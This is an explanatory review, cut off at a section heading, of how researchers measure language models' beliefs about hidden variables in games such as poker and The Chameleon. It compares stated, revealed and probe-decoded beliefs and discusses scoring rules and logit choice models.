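# Asking language models what they believe about a hidden variable, and how their answers compare with their behaviour

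## Hidden variables, beliefs and the ways to measure them

Researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players in games with hidden variables. A hidden variable is a fact that affects the outcome but that the model cannot observe, such as an opponent's card, a secret word or another player's role. To play well, the model has to guess at it. Game theorists call this guess a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the variable's possible values, for instance 5% for each of twenty cards. Calling it a belief does not imply that the model is conscious. Researchers can ask a model for its belief, work it out from the model's choices, or read it from the numbers inside the network, and these methods often give different results.

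Suppose a model is playing poker with cards numbered 1 to 20, where the highest card wins. It holds the 11, and its one remaining opponent has just checked (declined to bet). The model bets 50 chips, which makes more sense if the opponent's card is low than if it is high. A researcher then takes the same game text but replaces the request for a move with a question about the opponent's card, and the model gives a 70% probability that the card is above 11. It is unclear which response reflects the model's belief, because the bet suggests a low card and the answer suggests a high one. The model may have been bluffing, hoping to make an opponent with a higher card fold. Or it may have produced the 70% estimate only because it was asked, and used nothing like it when deciding to bet.

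That case is invented, but models do something close to it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) read what models wrote before each move in two forms of poker. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, held a three and a ten and wrote that the hand was not strong and that folding was best, but then it raised. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 traces per model, on a scale from 0 to 2, for how well the model's actions matched its reasoning. Scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers). So these models mostly did what their reasoning recommended. The samples are small, the models are old by now, and the grader was one of the models under test. The scores also compare only the recommended move with the actual move, so they don't measure the model's guess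 about the opponent's cards.

### Asking, inferring and decoding

The simplest way to measure that guess is a verbal probe, in which the researcher asks the model for its guess or its probabilities. The answer is the reported belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) add the question to the end of the same game text the model would otherwise use to choose its move.

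To infer a belief from choices, the researcher assumes something about the model's goals and how noisily it chooses, then looks for the belief that best explains its choices, called the revealed belief. Economists can infer people's beliefs from bets, since someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this method works for models, because a model cannot receive the dollar and may have no preference for money. Games reduce this problem a little because the prompt states the payoffs and the aim of maximising them, which gives the researcher at least a reasonable assumption about the model's goal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also avoid relying on any single choice by collecting 16 responses to each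 case, 13 of them decisions, and treating each as a noisy sign of one underlying belief.

An internal probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read the hidden variable from the model's activations (the long lists of numbers a network computes between input and output) instead of from its output. The probe's estimate is called the decoded belief. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), the best possible prediction of the next event in a poker hand is an average over the cards the opponent might hold, weighted by how likely each one is. Training on prediction therefore pushes a network to keep track of those weights, which is a theoretical reason to expect that a probe can decode them. The network may not use them when it picks a move, and Sobotka and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of a decoded belief does not assume that it does.

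The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. In the invented case, if the opponent always calls and has a 70% chance of holding the higher card, betting loses 20 chips on average (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 50), so checking is better. The belief-action gap is the difference between what a model does and the best response to its reported or decoded belief.

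### True, calibrated, or behind the choice

A model's report about a hidden variable can be right in three senses. The report can be true, as when the model says its opponent holds a high card and the opponent does. The model's probabilities can be calibrated, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out true. And the report can match whatever drove the model's choice.

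These questions can easily have different answers for the same model. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance on every deal that a certain opponent holds a card above 10. Half the deck is above 10, so its reports are perfectly calibrated over many deals, but they don't help predict any particular hand. If the model also folds when that opponent bets heavily and calls when the bets are small, its play distinguishes strong hands from weak ones, a difference its report omits. The model with the 11 could fail in another way. If the opponent turns over a 17, the model's report pointed towards the truth, but unless the bet was a bluff, the report did not match what drove the bet.

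### The games

In each round of a repeated matrix game, two players simultaneously choose action A or B, and a table that both can see gives the points for each combination. The hidden variable is usually the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues use a fixed probability of playing A, which the model must infer from past rounds. In one table from their prompts, however, B earns the model more than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 points against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4), so playing B there gives no evidence of what the model believes about the opponent.

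Generalized Kuhn Poker extends a toy game with two players and three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. In the original game, as described in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), the first player may bet a dollar, and the other then matches the bet or folds and forfeits the hand. Sobotka and colleagues use a version with three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. Each player receives one card, and the player with the highest card among those who have not folded wins the pot.

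In the party game The Chameleon, all players see a category and a list of possible secret words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, learns which word is the secret one. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote, or by guessing the word after being caught. The chameleon therefore has to infer the word, and the other players have to infer who the chameleon is.

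In Werewolf, players have secret roles. One or more werewolves try to eliminate the other players, who try to identify the werewolves from the conversation and vote them out. Werewolf is based on an older game, Mafia, which has the same structure, with a secret mafia among townspeople.

### Two measures of error

An opponent's strategy is itself a probability distribution, so scoring a guess about it means comparing two distributions. The usual measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

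TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and B with probability 0.72, and the model reports 0.50 for each, the distance is ½ (0.22 + 0.22) = 0.22. This is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event.

The Brier score is commonly used to measure the accuracy of a stated probability when the claim is either true or false, such as "the opponent's card is above 11". It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the card is above 11 and 0.49 if it is not, while an answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

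The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7, and who reports 0.7, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to certainty raises the expected score to 0.30. If the score used plain distance instead of its square, exaggerating would lower the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report alone has the best expected score. Experimenters can therefore give people a reason to be candid by paying them a dollar minus their Brier score, which comes to 91 or 51 cents for a report of 0.7. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect such a payment. The score still measures how accurate the model's report is, but it doesn't give the model that incentive to be candid.

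Some researchers calculate the Brier score by adding up the squared errors over every possible answer, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities stay consistent across related questions. The systems it evaluated had Brier scores between 0.145 and 0.541. The benchmark also includes a dummy model that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to every answer. This model had a worse Brier score than any of the evaluated systems, 0.602, but scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence.

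### What counts as a belief

Which measurement better reflects what the model believes depends partly on what a belief is. No theory of belief is universally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and applying the word to artificial agents is controversial. Two accounts of belief are relevant to the experiments.

On one view, a belief is a state that predicts behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version to AI agents. In this version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Smolin and Wilder take a similar approach when they ask whether an observer can use a single number, inferred from some of a model's responses, to predict the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a standard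 objection to older versions of the view. Two people who both expect rain may behave differently because one of them likes getting wet, so behaviour determines a belief only together with assumptions about desires. The possible bluff with the 11 raises the same problem. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the best-known defenders of a related view, accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit someone's behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which belief the person holds.

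Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside. A model's behaviour is a thin basis for interpretation, they argue, whereas researchers have complete access to its activations. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- accuracy, on questions where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence, which covers rough obedience to the laws of probability and the same verdict on a sentence and its paraphrase;
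- uniformity, so that one method of decoding works for cities as well as for numbers;
- use, meaning that the model relies on the representation in producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

They think no single one of these is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes scored above 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is an even weaker test, since the dummy model in *JevBench* is almost coherent. Requiring perfect coherence, however, would rule out almost everything. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' measured beliefs, though most needed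 only modest adjustment to reach it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that probes cannot tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose at hand. A bluffer may act as though the opponent will fold without believing that they will. Acceptance varies with the stakes and belief responds to evidence, so separating them requires observing behaviour in many contexts. This objection seems right about a probe trained and tested in one setting. It is less damaging to the four criteria as a whole, because the criterion of use already ties the representation to what the model does. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls these patterns "quasi-beliefs", which lets researchers study them without first deciding whether a model has a mind.

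### Why a known answer helps

One problem with factual sentences is that true ones are often also easy to verify online or widely believed, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. Using a shuffled deck removes most of this problem. The experimenter deals the card at random, records it, and can compare the reported, revealed and decoded beliefs with it. Sobotka and colleagues therefore make accuracy their main criterion for decoding a belief. The rules also fix the payoffs, so the experimenter can work out the best response to any belief and compare it with the model's move.

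The opponent's card alone is an imperfect standard for judging a belief, because a reasonable belief can be wrong on a given deal. A player who holds the 11 and has seen no betting should put 9/19, about 47%, on a higher card, even when the opponent happens to hold the 20. In some games the experimenter can calculate the belief that the evidence supports. One matrix-game prompt describes two possible types of opponent, which play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63. If both types are equally likely at the start, a single A raises the probability of the second type to 0.63 / (0.28 + 0.63), or about 0.69. The same calculation in poker requires knowing how an opponent would bet with each possible card. The opponents in Sobotka and colleagues' poker games are also language models, so the researchers give the opponent's model each card in turn and record the probability it assigns to the bet that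 the opponent actually placed.

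## How a verbal probe is built and what changes its answer

A researcher builds a verbal probe by pausing a game, adding a question to the text so far, specifying the answer's format, and converting the reply into numbers to compare with the truth. The result can depend on the question's wording, its position in the conversation, the answer's format, and which part of the output the researcher reads.

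### The questions

Sobotka and colleagues write a different question for each hidden variable. In the matrix games, they ask the model for the other player's most likely policy and explain that a policy is a probability distribution over actions. The model must reply with only a single line of JSON, a standard format for structured data, that gives a probability for each action.

The words "most likely" make this question slightly ambiguous. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly at random. If the opponent has played one round and chose A, the most likely strategy is to play A every time. But the average probability of A, weighted by how likely each strategy now is, is two-thirds, and a player needs that average to work out a best response. After k plays of A in n rounds, the first answer is k/n and the second is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the difference shrinks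 as the game goes on. Some models wrote fractions such as 4/6 and 2/6, which look like simple counts. The reply also leaves out how sure the model is, since an answer of 0.5 could follow thirty evenly split rounds or none.

In poker, the model reads the rules, its own card and the full betting history, and the researchers ask which card a particular opponent most likely has. The model must reply with only the number. In The Chameleon, they remind the model playing the chameleon that everyone else knows the secret word, and ask which word on the list the others are hiding. They ask the other players who the chameleon is, and accept only a player number.

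### Reading the answer

For strategies, Sobotka and colleagues use the probabilities that the model writes. For cards and words, they use the probabilities that the model computes before it writes its answer. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers take the probabilities of the tokens that match a possible answer, such as the numbers 1 to 20, and rescale them to add up to 100%.

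A model's answer-token probabilities give a distribution over the cards, but this need not be the model's belief. Suppose a model thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent holds card 20 and a 5% chance for each of 18 other cards (it holds the remaining card itself). The correct answer to "which card is most likely?" is "20", and a good model will give that answer with near certainty. Its answer-token probabilities will then be close to 100% for card 20 and 0% for the rest, a total variation distance of about 0.90 from its belief. If a researcher treated the 100% as a forecast that the opponent holds card 20, the model would look very overconfident even if it had weighed the evidence perfectly. The expected Brier score of that forecast would be 0.90, against 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

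This does no harm when the researcher only counts how often the top card is right, but it matters when the same numbers are used as a full distribution. Sobotka and colleagues apparently use them that way when they measure how a model's verbal belief about the card shifts after each bet.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the general argument with a coin that favours heads. A model that continues ordinary text about the coin will partly reproduce how often people write "heads", whatever the coin. A model that tries to predict the toss correctly should say "heads" every time. Neither habit yields the coin's actual probability, so they recommend asking the model to write the probability down. They also explain why training makes the mismatch likely. A model first learns to match the frequencies in its training text, but later training rewards one response at a time, and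 the highest reward comes from always giving the best response. (Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits the effect.)

The main ways of reading an answer give very different results in the card example, even for a model that answers perfectly.

| Read-out | Perfect answer in the card example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single guess | "20" | Looks the same whether the model is 10% or 99% sure |
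| Written distribution | 10% for card 20, 5% for each of 18 others | The model has to put its uncertainty into numbers |
| Short list with leftover | 10% for card 20, 5% each for two others, 80% for the rest | Does not separate the unnamed cards |
| Answer-token probabilities | Nearly 100% for "20" | Measures certainty about what to answer |
| Thirty written draws | About three 20s, and one or two of each other card | Too few draws to tell 5% from 10% |

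*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses the short list in a chess variant where players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. On each turn, the model names squares that may hold the opponent's royal piece, gives a probability for each, and assigns the remaining probability to "some other opponent piece". This keeps the answer manageable, but Joshi warns that a missing square is hard to interpret. The model may not have considered it, judged it unlikely, or left it out because the format encourages a short list.

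Token probabilities have their own technical problems. A phrase such as "industrial revolution" takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given those before it, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) explains. Some models also split numbers, such as 17 into "1" and "7", so a first token of "1" could begin any of eleven cards. Sobotka and colleagues reran the poker games with cards lettered A to T and larger bets, and accuracy on the opponent's card stayed about the same, so number splitting probably does not explain their results. Rescaling the probabilities of valid answers to add up to 100% can also hide a failure to answer, for example when a model puts only 30% of its probability on valid cards and the rest on opening words such as "Based on".

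The evidence on which read-out is more accurate is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written distributions because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that they expressed the spread of human opinion better than token probabilities or strings of draws. By contrast, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who concluded that models' written confidence is less reliable than their token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. That review concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. When a question has one correct answer, probability spread across several tokens can be a sign that the model doesn't know it. With a hidden card, a model can be certain which guess is best and still expect that guess to be wrong nine times in ten. A written distribution therefore seems the better choice for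 cards, but neither comparison tested it on them.

### Stated answers and next-token probabilities

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between a model's reply to a question, which they called its "stated answer", and its next-token probabilities, which they called its "revealed belief", in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Here "revealed belief" does not mean a belief inferred from choices.) They tested open models from the spring of 2024 in more than 500 settings involving dice, coins and choices between labelled options.

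To get a stated answer, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about, for example, the probability that a die lands on 2, and recorded how much probability the model gave to the wrong options. For the next-token measure, they had the model complete a passage about a fair die that ended "The die lands on face", and compared its next-token probabilities with the correct ones. They mainly reported the largest error for any single outcome.

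With one fair die, the stated answers were almost always right, but the token probabilities favoured face 1. Llama-3-70B, one of the larger models, made no errors in its stated answers about three coins, but its token probability for one of the possible numbers of heads was off by 0.30. Another test's passage said that a four-sided die had just landed on 1 and that the next roll was independent. Llama-3-70B's stated answer was wrong only 1% of the time, but its token probabilities were off by as much as 0.21, so it gave one of the faces about 4% or 46% instead of 25%.

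The pattern reversed when the passage gave partial information. For example, a four-sided die that has landed on an even number greater than 2 must show a 4, but ten of the eleven models in the results chose a wrong multiple-choice answer at least 95% of the time. Yet for eight of those ten, the largest error in the token probabilities was 0.12 or less. So neither measure was consistently better. Small differences between the two error figures are also hard to interpret, because one is a gap between probabilities and the other is a rate of wrong answers.

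Mondal and colleagues treated the token probabilities as the model's exact beliefs. Wagner and Abend's argument casts doubt on that, since a preference for face 1 may reflect how people write about dice rather than a belief that the die is loaded.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a cleaner case by asking models to draw from a distribution described in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly named the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families, but its draws were far off. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better without special training, and the best change to prompts or sampling removed only 19% of the error. Training aimed at the problem cut the probability of heads to 4.1% and took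 one to three hours of GPU time.

The correct distribution was in the prompt and the model could repeat it, so its bad draws are only weak evidence that it held some other belief about the coin. The same caution applies to Mondal and colleagues' results. Arabi and colleagues also cite evidence that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes sampling worse. This fits another of the 2024 findings, that models without that training had token probabilities at least as accurate as the assistant versions' were.

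### Where to put the question

Joshi's model returns its move and its belief in the same response. Both come from the same moment in the game, but asking for the belief may change the move. A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so whichever part comes first can influence the other. If the belief comes first, the model may choose a move to match it, and if the move comes first, the stated belief may be a justification for the move.

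Researchers can keep a model's stated belief from affecting its decision by asking for each in a separate conversation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the same medical evidence twice. In one conversation the model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition, and in the other it diagnoses the condition, rules it out or declines to decide. Experimenters can't do this with people, whose later choices may change once they have stated a belief. The drawback is that the two answers come from separate runs, and a question about probability may prompt the model to weigh evidence that it would have ignored when making the decision.

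To keep a probe from affecting a long game, researchers usually copy the player's conversation, put the question to the copy and continue play from the original. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, do this in Mafia after every public message. They searched 113,794 messages from the players' own conversations and found no trace of the private questions. They also ran 120 games with probes and 120 without. The mafia won 84 of the games with probes and 89 of those without. This difference is well within chance, although the confidence interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer wins with probes to 7 more. Because the answers never enter the original conversation, the comparison mostly checks that the software works as intended.

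Probing a copy keeps the question from affecting the game, but the answers can still vary. When Karpov and colleagues asked again from the same saved state, 46.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. Their system can also show a model its earlier probe answers alongside the next question. This makes the reports easier to follow over time, but the model may then stick to what it said before.

The copy may also not be in the same state as the player, since the last thing it reads is a question about a card instead of a request for a move. In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues used a model's activations just before it chose a move to predict what it would say if asked for its belief, and found this easier to predict than the truth. They take this as a sign that the two requests set off similar processing, but the evidence is indirect and correlational, and it does not show that the answer and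 the move depend on the same estimate.

### Wording, scales and room to reason

Sobotka and colleagues found that moderate changes to the prompt made little difference to average accuracy. They swapped the action labels, replaced A and B with Z and Y, and put the description of the opponent's possible types before or after the history of play. They also rewrote the matrix game as a chief executive's decision, and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy. These rewritten versions caused no consistent drop in accuracy, except that the smaller models became substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy and the secret word. A model may still answer different versions of the same question differently, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

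Confidence measurements are more fragile. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang held a model's answer fixed and varied the text around it when they read the answer's token probability. This changed the gap between written and token confidence by about as much as the size of the gap itself. Changing the prompt's instruction had more effect than changing where the answer began. According to Joshi's summary, the choice of procedure alone could determine whether written or token confidence looked better calibrated in half of the twelve configurations tested. The experiments covered short factual questions and mostly used small open models, so the size of the effect may be different in games.

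The answer scale also affects the answer. Researchers usually ask for a number from 0 to 100, but *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that a scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave more informative confidence scores. Some researchers use words instead. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. Ten labels may be enough for a multiple-choice question with four options, but in the card example, all 18 of the 5% cards would fall under "No chance", and card 20 would be on the border between "No chance" and "Really unlikely". Models may also interpret such phrases inconsistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it accompanied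 a statement they believed.

A strict format also produces missing answers. In Joshi's chess games, the main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave a valid move and a valid belief 89.3% of the time on isolated positions, but only 60.9% of the time in real games. The rate fell from 85.6% in its first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, with nothing hidden and the same answer format, it fell less, from 85.8% to 65.7%. These figures measure whether Joshi could read the answer, not its accuracy. Only readable answers receive a score, so results from late in a game are based on fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

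Most of the probes described here also forbid the model to reason before it answers. A model that must reply with one number has to do all its computation before it writes the first token, whereas a reasoning model can work through the history in writing. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, gave much more accurate verbal beliefs in almost every test. Those models are also stronger in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. Yamin and colleagues made a closer comparison by running GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. With high reasoning, its probabilities varied least between two wordings of the question. Joshi found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, always made legal moves but gave a usable belief only 3.8% of the time.

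Reasoning makes a report more useful as a forecast but can make it a poorer guide to the move. If the model reasons for a page about the opponent's card and then bets in a separate run without reasoning, the report may describe a conclusion the model never reached when it bet. Sobotka and colleagues avoid this with their open models by requiring a one-line reply to both requests. Reasoning also makes answer-token probabilities even less informative. Once a model has written that the opponent probably holds the 20, it will almost certainly answer "20", so the remaining uncertainty shows up only as variation between runs.

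### Scoring rules and the problem of payment

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people who earn money from a good score do best to report what they believe. A little algebra shows why. If a player believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the belief, so the player can't change it by misreporting. The first term is zero when the report equals the belief and grows with the square of the difference between them.

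The same holds for a distribution over many cards, where the score is the sum of the squared errors for every card. In the card example, an honest report has an expected score of 0.945, while a report that puts 100% on card 20 has an expected score of 1.80. Accuracy, which counts only correct top guesses, gives a player no reason to be honest about how likely the guess is, because a player who puts 11% on card 20 and one who puts 100% on it are each right one time in ten.

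The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives the player a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the player gave to the true value. Sobotka and colleagues train their internal probes on this score, using up to 2,600 games with known answers, but they do not train the verbal probes. If the internal probes do better, part of the reason could be that they were trained to turn information into good probabilities.

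Paying people for a good score works if they want more money and don't mind risk. Someone who dislikes risk will move their report towards 50%, which makes the payment less variable. A poker player who earns money from both the hand and the report can also hedge by betting as if the opponent's card is low and reporting that it is probably high.

A model can't collect a reward, and Yamin and colleagues add that the promise of one is hard to make credible in a simulation. They told models that their answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the reported probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. It is hard to infer much about honesty from either result. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 may already have been candid, or may have ignored the instruction, and the change in Llama's answers does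 not show whether they were closer to its belief with or without the instruction.

Training comes closer to a real payment, since a reward during training changes what a model later writes. Joshi cites ConfTuner, which trains models to state their confidence using a version of the Brier score. Ordinary training can have the opposite effect. Joshi also cites a finding that the reward models used to train assistants give higher scores to confident wording regardless of the quality of the answer. Paying a person is meant to draw out a belief the person already has, while training on a proper score teaches the model to make more accurate statements. A model could learn to forecast its opponents' cards well this way and still bet exactly as it did before.

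## How a belief is inferred from choices

A revealed belief is easiest to work out for a model that wants only points and always picks the better action. Suppose such a model and its opponent each choose A or B, and the model earns these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 6 | 1 |
| Model plays B | 2 | 4 |

Let p be the model's probability that the opponent will play A. The expected payoff of A is 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p, and the expected payoff of B is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p. The difference is 7p − 3, so A is the better action when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the model plays A, the researcher learns only that p is above 0.43. The model could be certain the opponent will play A, or it could think B slightly more likely.

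The researcher can narrow the range by changing the payoffs. Raising the payoff for playing B against A from 2 to 4 moves the threshold to 0.60, and raising it to 5 moves the threshold to 0.75. A model that plays A at the thresholds of 0.43 and 0.60 but B at 0.75 must have a p between 0.60 and 0.75.

Inferring a belief from the payoffs at which a player switches actions works only if the belief stays the same while the payoffs change. That assumption is reasonable when the opponent plays A with a fixed probability, as in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, but a strategic opponent may respond to the new payoffs. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2020) uses a family of games in which one payoff, X, sets a player's threshold at 20/(20 + X). The threshold is 0.2 when X is 80 and 0.8 when X is 5. Standard game theory predicts that the opponent's play will change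 with X, so a player who switches actions may also have changed their belief.

A researcher can use bets with known odds to infer a player's belief about an opponent. For example, the player chooses between 10 points if the opponent plays A and a 60% chance of 10 points. A player who chooses the first thinks the probability that the opponent will play A is above 60%. Because both bets have the same prize, the player's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. Varying the known chance in steps of 5 percentage points locates the player's estimate to within 5 percentage points, and a researcher who halves the remaining range each time needs at most five bets.

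*Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) describes a method in which people make all the choices on the list at once by reporting a cutoff. The experimenter draws the alternative bet's chance of winning at random. If it is below the cutoff, the person gets the bet on the event, and if it is above, they get the alternative bet. The best cutoff is the probability the person actually assigns to the event, because any other could leave them with the bet they think is worse.

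### Allowing for mistakes

A model that receives the same prompt several times may play A in some runs and B in others, which a fixed threshold cannot explain. Researchers therefore often assume that the model usually picks the better action, and does so more reliably when the difference in payoff is larger. The most common version is the logit rule, which for this game is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(7p − 3)))

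Here k measures how strongly the model responds to payoffs. At k = 0 the model chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the better action. Solving for the belief gives

p = (3 + ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) / k) / 7

If the model plays A in 80% of runs, the logarithm is about 1.39, and the inferred belief depends on k:

| Assumed k | Inferred p |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No probability fits |
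| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.45 |

The same choices could come from a model that strongly expects A but chooses with a lot of randomness, or from one that is nearly undecided but chooses with very little. When k is below about 0.35, even a model that was certain of A would play it less than 80% of the time.

Another game can separate the two explanations. In the version with a threshold of 0.75, the difference in expected payoff is 4p − 3. A model with p = 0.63 and k = 1 would play A there about 38% of the time, while one with p = 0.53 and k = 2 would do so about 14% of the time. This assumes that p and k are the same in both games. Researchers can also test the rule by doubling every payoff, which should have the same effect as doubling k. A model that plays A 80% of the time before and after the doubling is not following the rule.

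A researcher could instead assume only the two weaker conditions that Friedman and Ward test: that players choose the better action more than half the time, and that they choose an action more often as its expected payoff rises. Under these conditions alone, playing A 80% of the time shows only that p is above 0.43, the same conclusion a single choice of A supports if players always choose the better action. Friedman and Ward's subjects met the second condition, but in one of the two player roles they violated the first, choosing the worse action more often than the better one over a range of stated beliefs.

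### When belief makes no difference

A belief cannot be inferred from choices when one action is dominant, meaning that it has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. B was dominant in the table from Sobotka and colleagues' prompts.

When researchers generate payoffs at random, the best response is often the same for every belief. If they draw a model's four payoffs in a two-by-two game independently from the same range, action A has a one-half chance of paying more than B against an opponent who plays A, and a one-half chance against an opponent who plays B. A is therefore dominant in a quarter of games and B in another quarter, so in half of games the best response does not depend on the model's belief. Including these games when counting how often a model acts on its reported belief inflates the result, because a model that plays the dominant action appears consistent whatever belief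 it reports.

Whether belief matters can also depend on the number of players. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) describes a contest, given to 72 students, in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero is at least as good as any other choice whatever the opponent does. With three or more, the best number depends on what the others will pick. Only six of the students chose zero in both two-player contests, so a dominant action is not always obvious to the player.

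Games with a dominant action are still useful for measuring noise. If A always pays exactly 2 points more than B, the logit rule becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−2k)), which doesn't depend on the belief. A model that plays A 88% of the time in this game has a k of about 1. The researcher can then use that value in a game where the choice depends on the belief, if it is reasonable to assume that k is the same in both games.

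### Other explanations for a choice

A choice can look like evidence of a belief when it has some other cause. Schotter and Trevino give an example from the economist Charles Manski, who studied the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone who offers half may care about fairness, or may expect a smaller offer to be refused. Any particular assumption about what a language model wants is hard to justify, so Yamin and colleagues developed tests that don't require such an assumption.

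A model may prefer one action label regardless of payoff. Yamin and colleagues' account of near-rational choice includes an agent that balances expected payoff against staying close to its default behaviour. In the logit rule, a default preference for one label adds a constant to k(7p − 3). If the model would choose A 60% of the time when both actions paid the same, the constant is 0.41, and with k = 1 the belief inferred from playing A 80% of the time falls from 0.63 to 0.57. Researchers can remove this bias by swapping the labels and averaging the two results as log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which cancels the constant. After the swap, the model in this example would choose the action with A's original payoffs, now labelled B, only 64% of the time.

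Attitude to risk also moves the threshold. A cautious player needs a higher p before choosing A, because A's payoffs (6 or 1) vary more than B's (2 or 4). For a player who values points at their square root, the threshold is 0.49 instead of 0.43. Friedman and Ward avoided this problem by using chances of winning a prize as payoffs. Risk aversion may matter little in practice, at least for people. When Colman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) studied whether people's choices in games with three actions per player were best responses to their beliefs, allowing for risk aversion made little systematic difference.

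The model may also ignore some of the payoffs. If it always picks the action with the largest possible payoff, it will play A to get the 6, whatever it thinks of the opponent. It will also play A if it treats the opponent's actions as equally likely instead of trying to predict them, because 0.5 is above the threshold. Or it may count the opponent's points as well as its own, and then a threshold calculated from its own points alone will be wrong.

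Fixed habits are especially hard to detect in repeated games. In the example game, A is the best response to A and B is the best response to B, so a model that copies its opponent's last move acts like one that expects the opponent to repeat it. The researcher can distinguish them by changing the payoffs so that the best response to each action is the other one. A model that responds to a belief should then stop copying, while a model with a copying habit should continue. A model that ignores the history, such as one that alternates between A and B, will make the same moves even if the researcher changes the opponent's past moves.

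### Whether people act on what they say they believe

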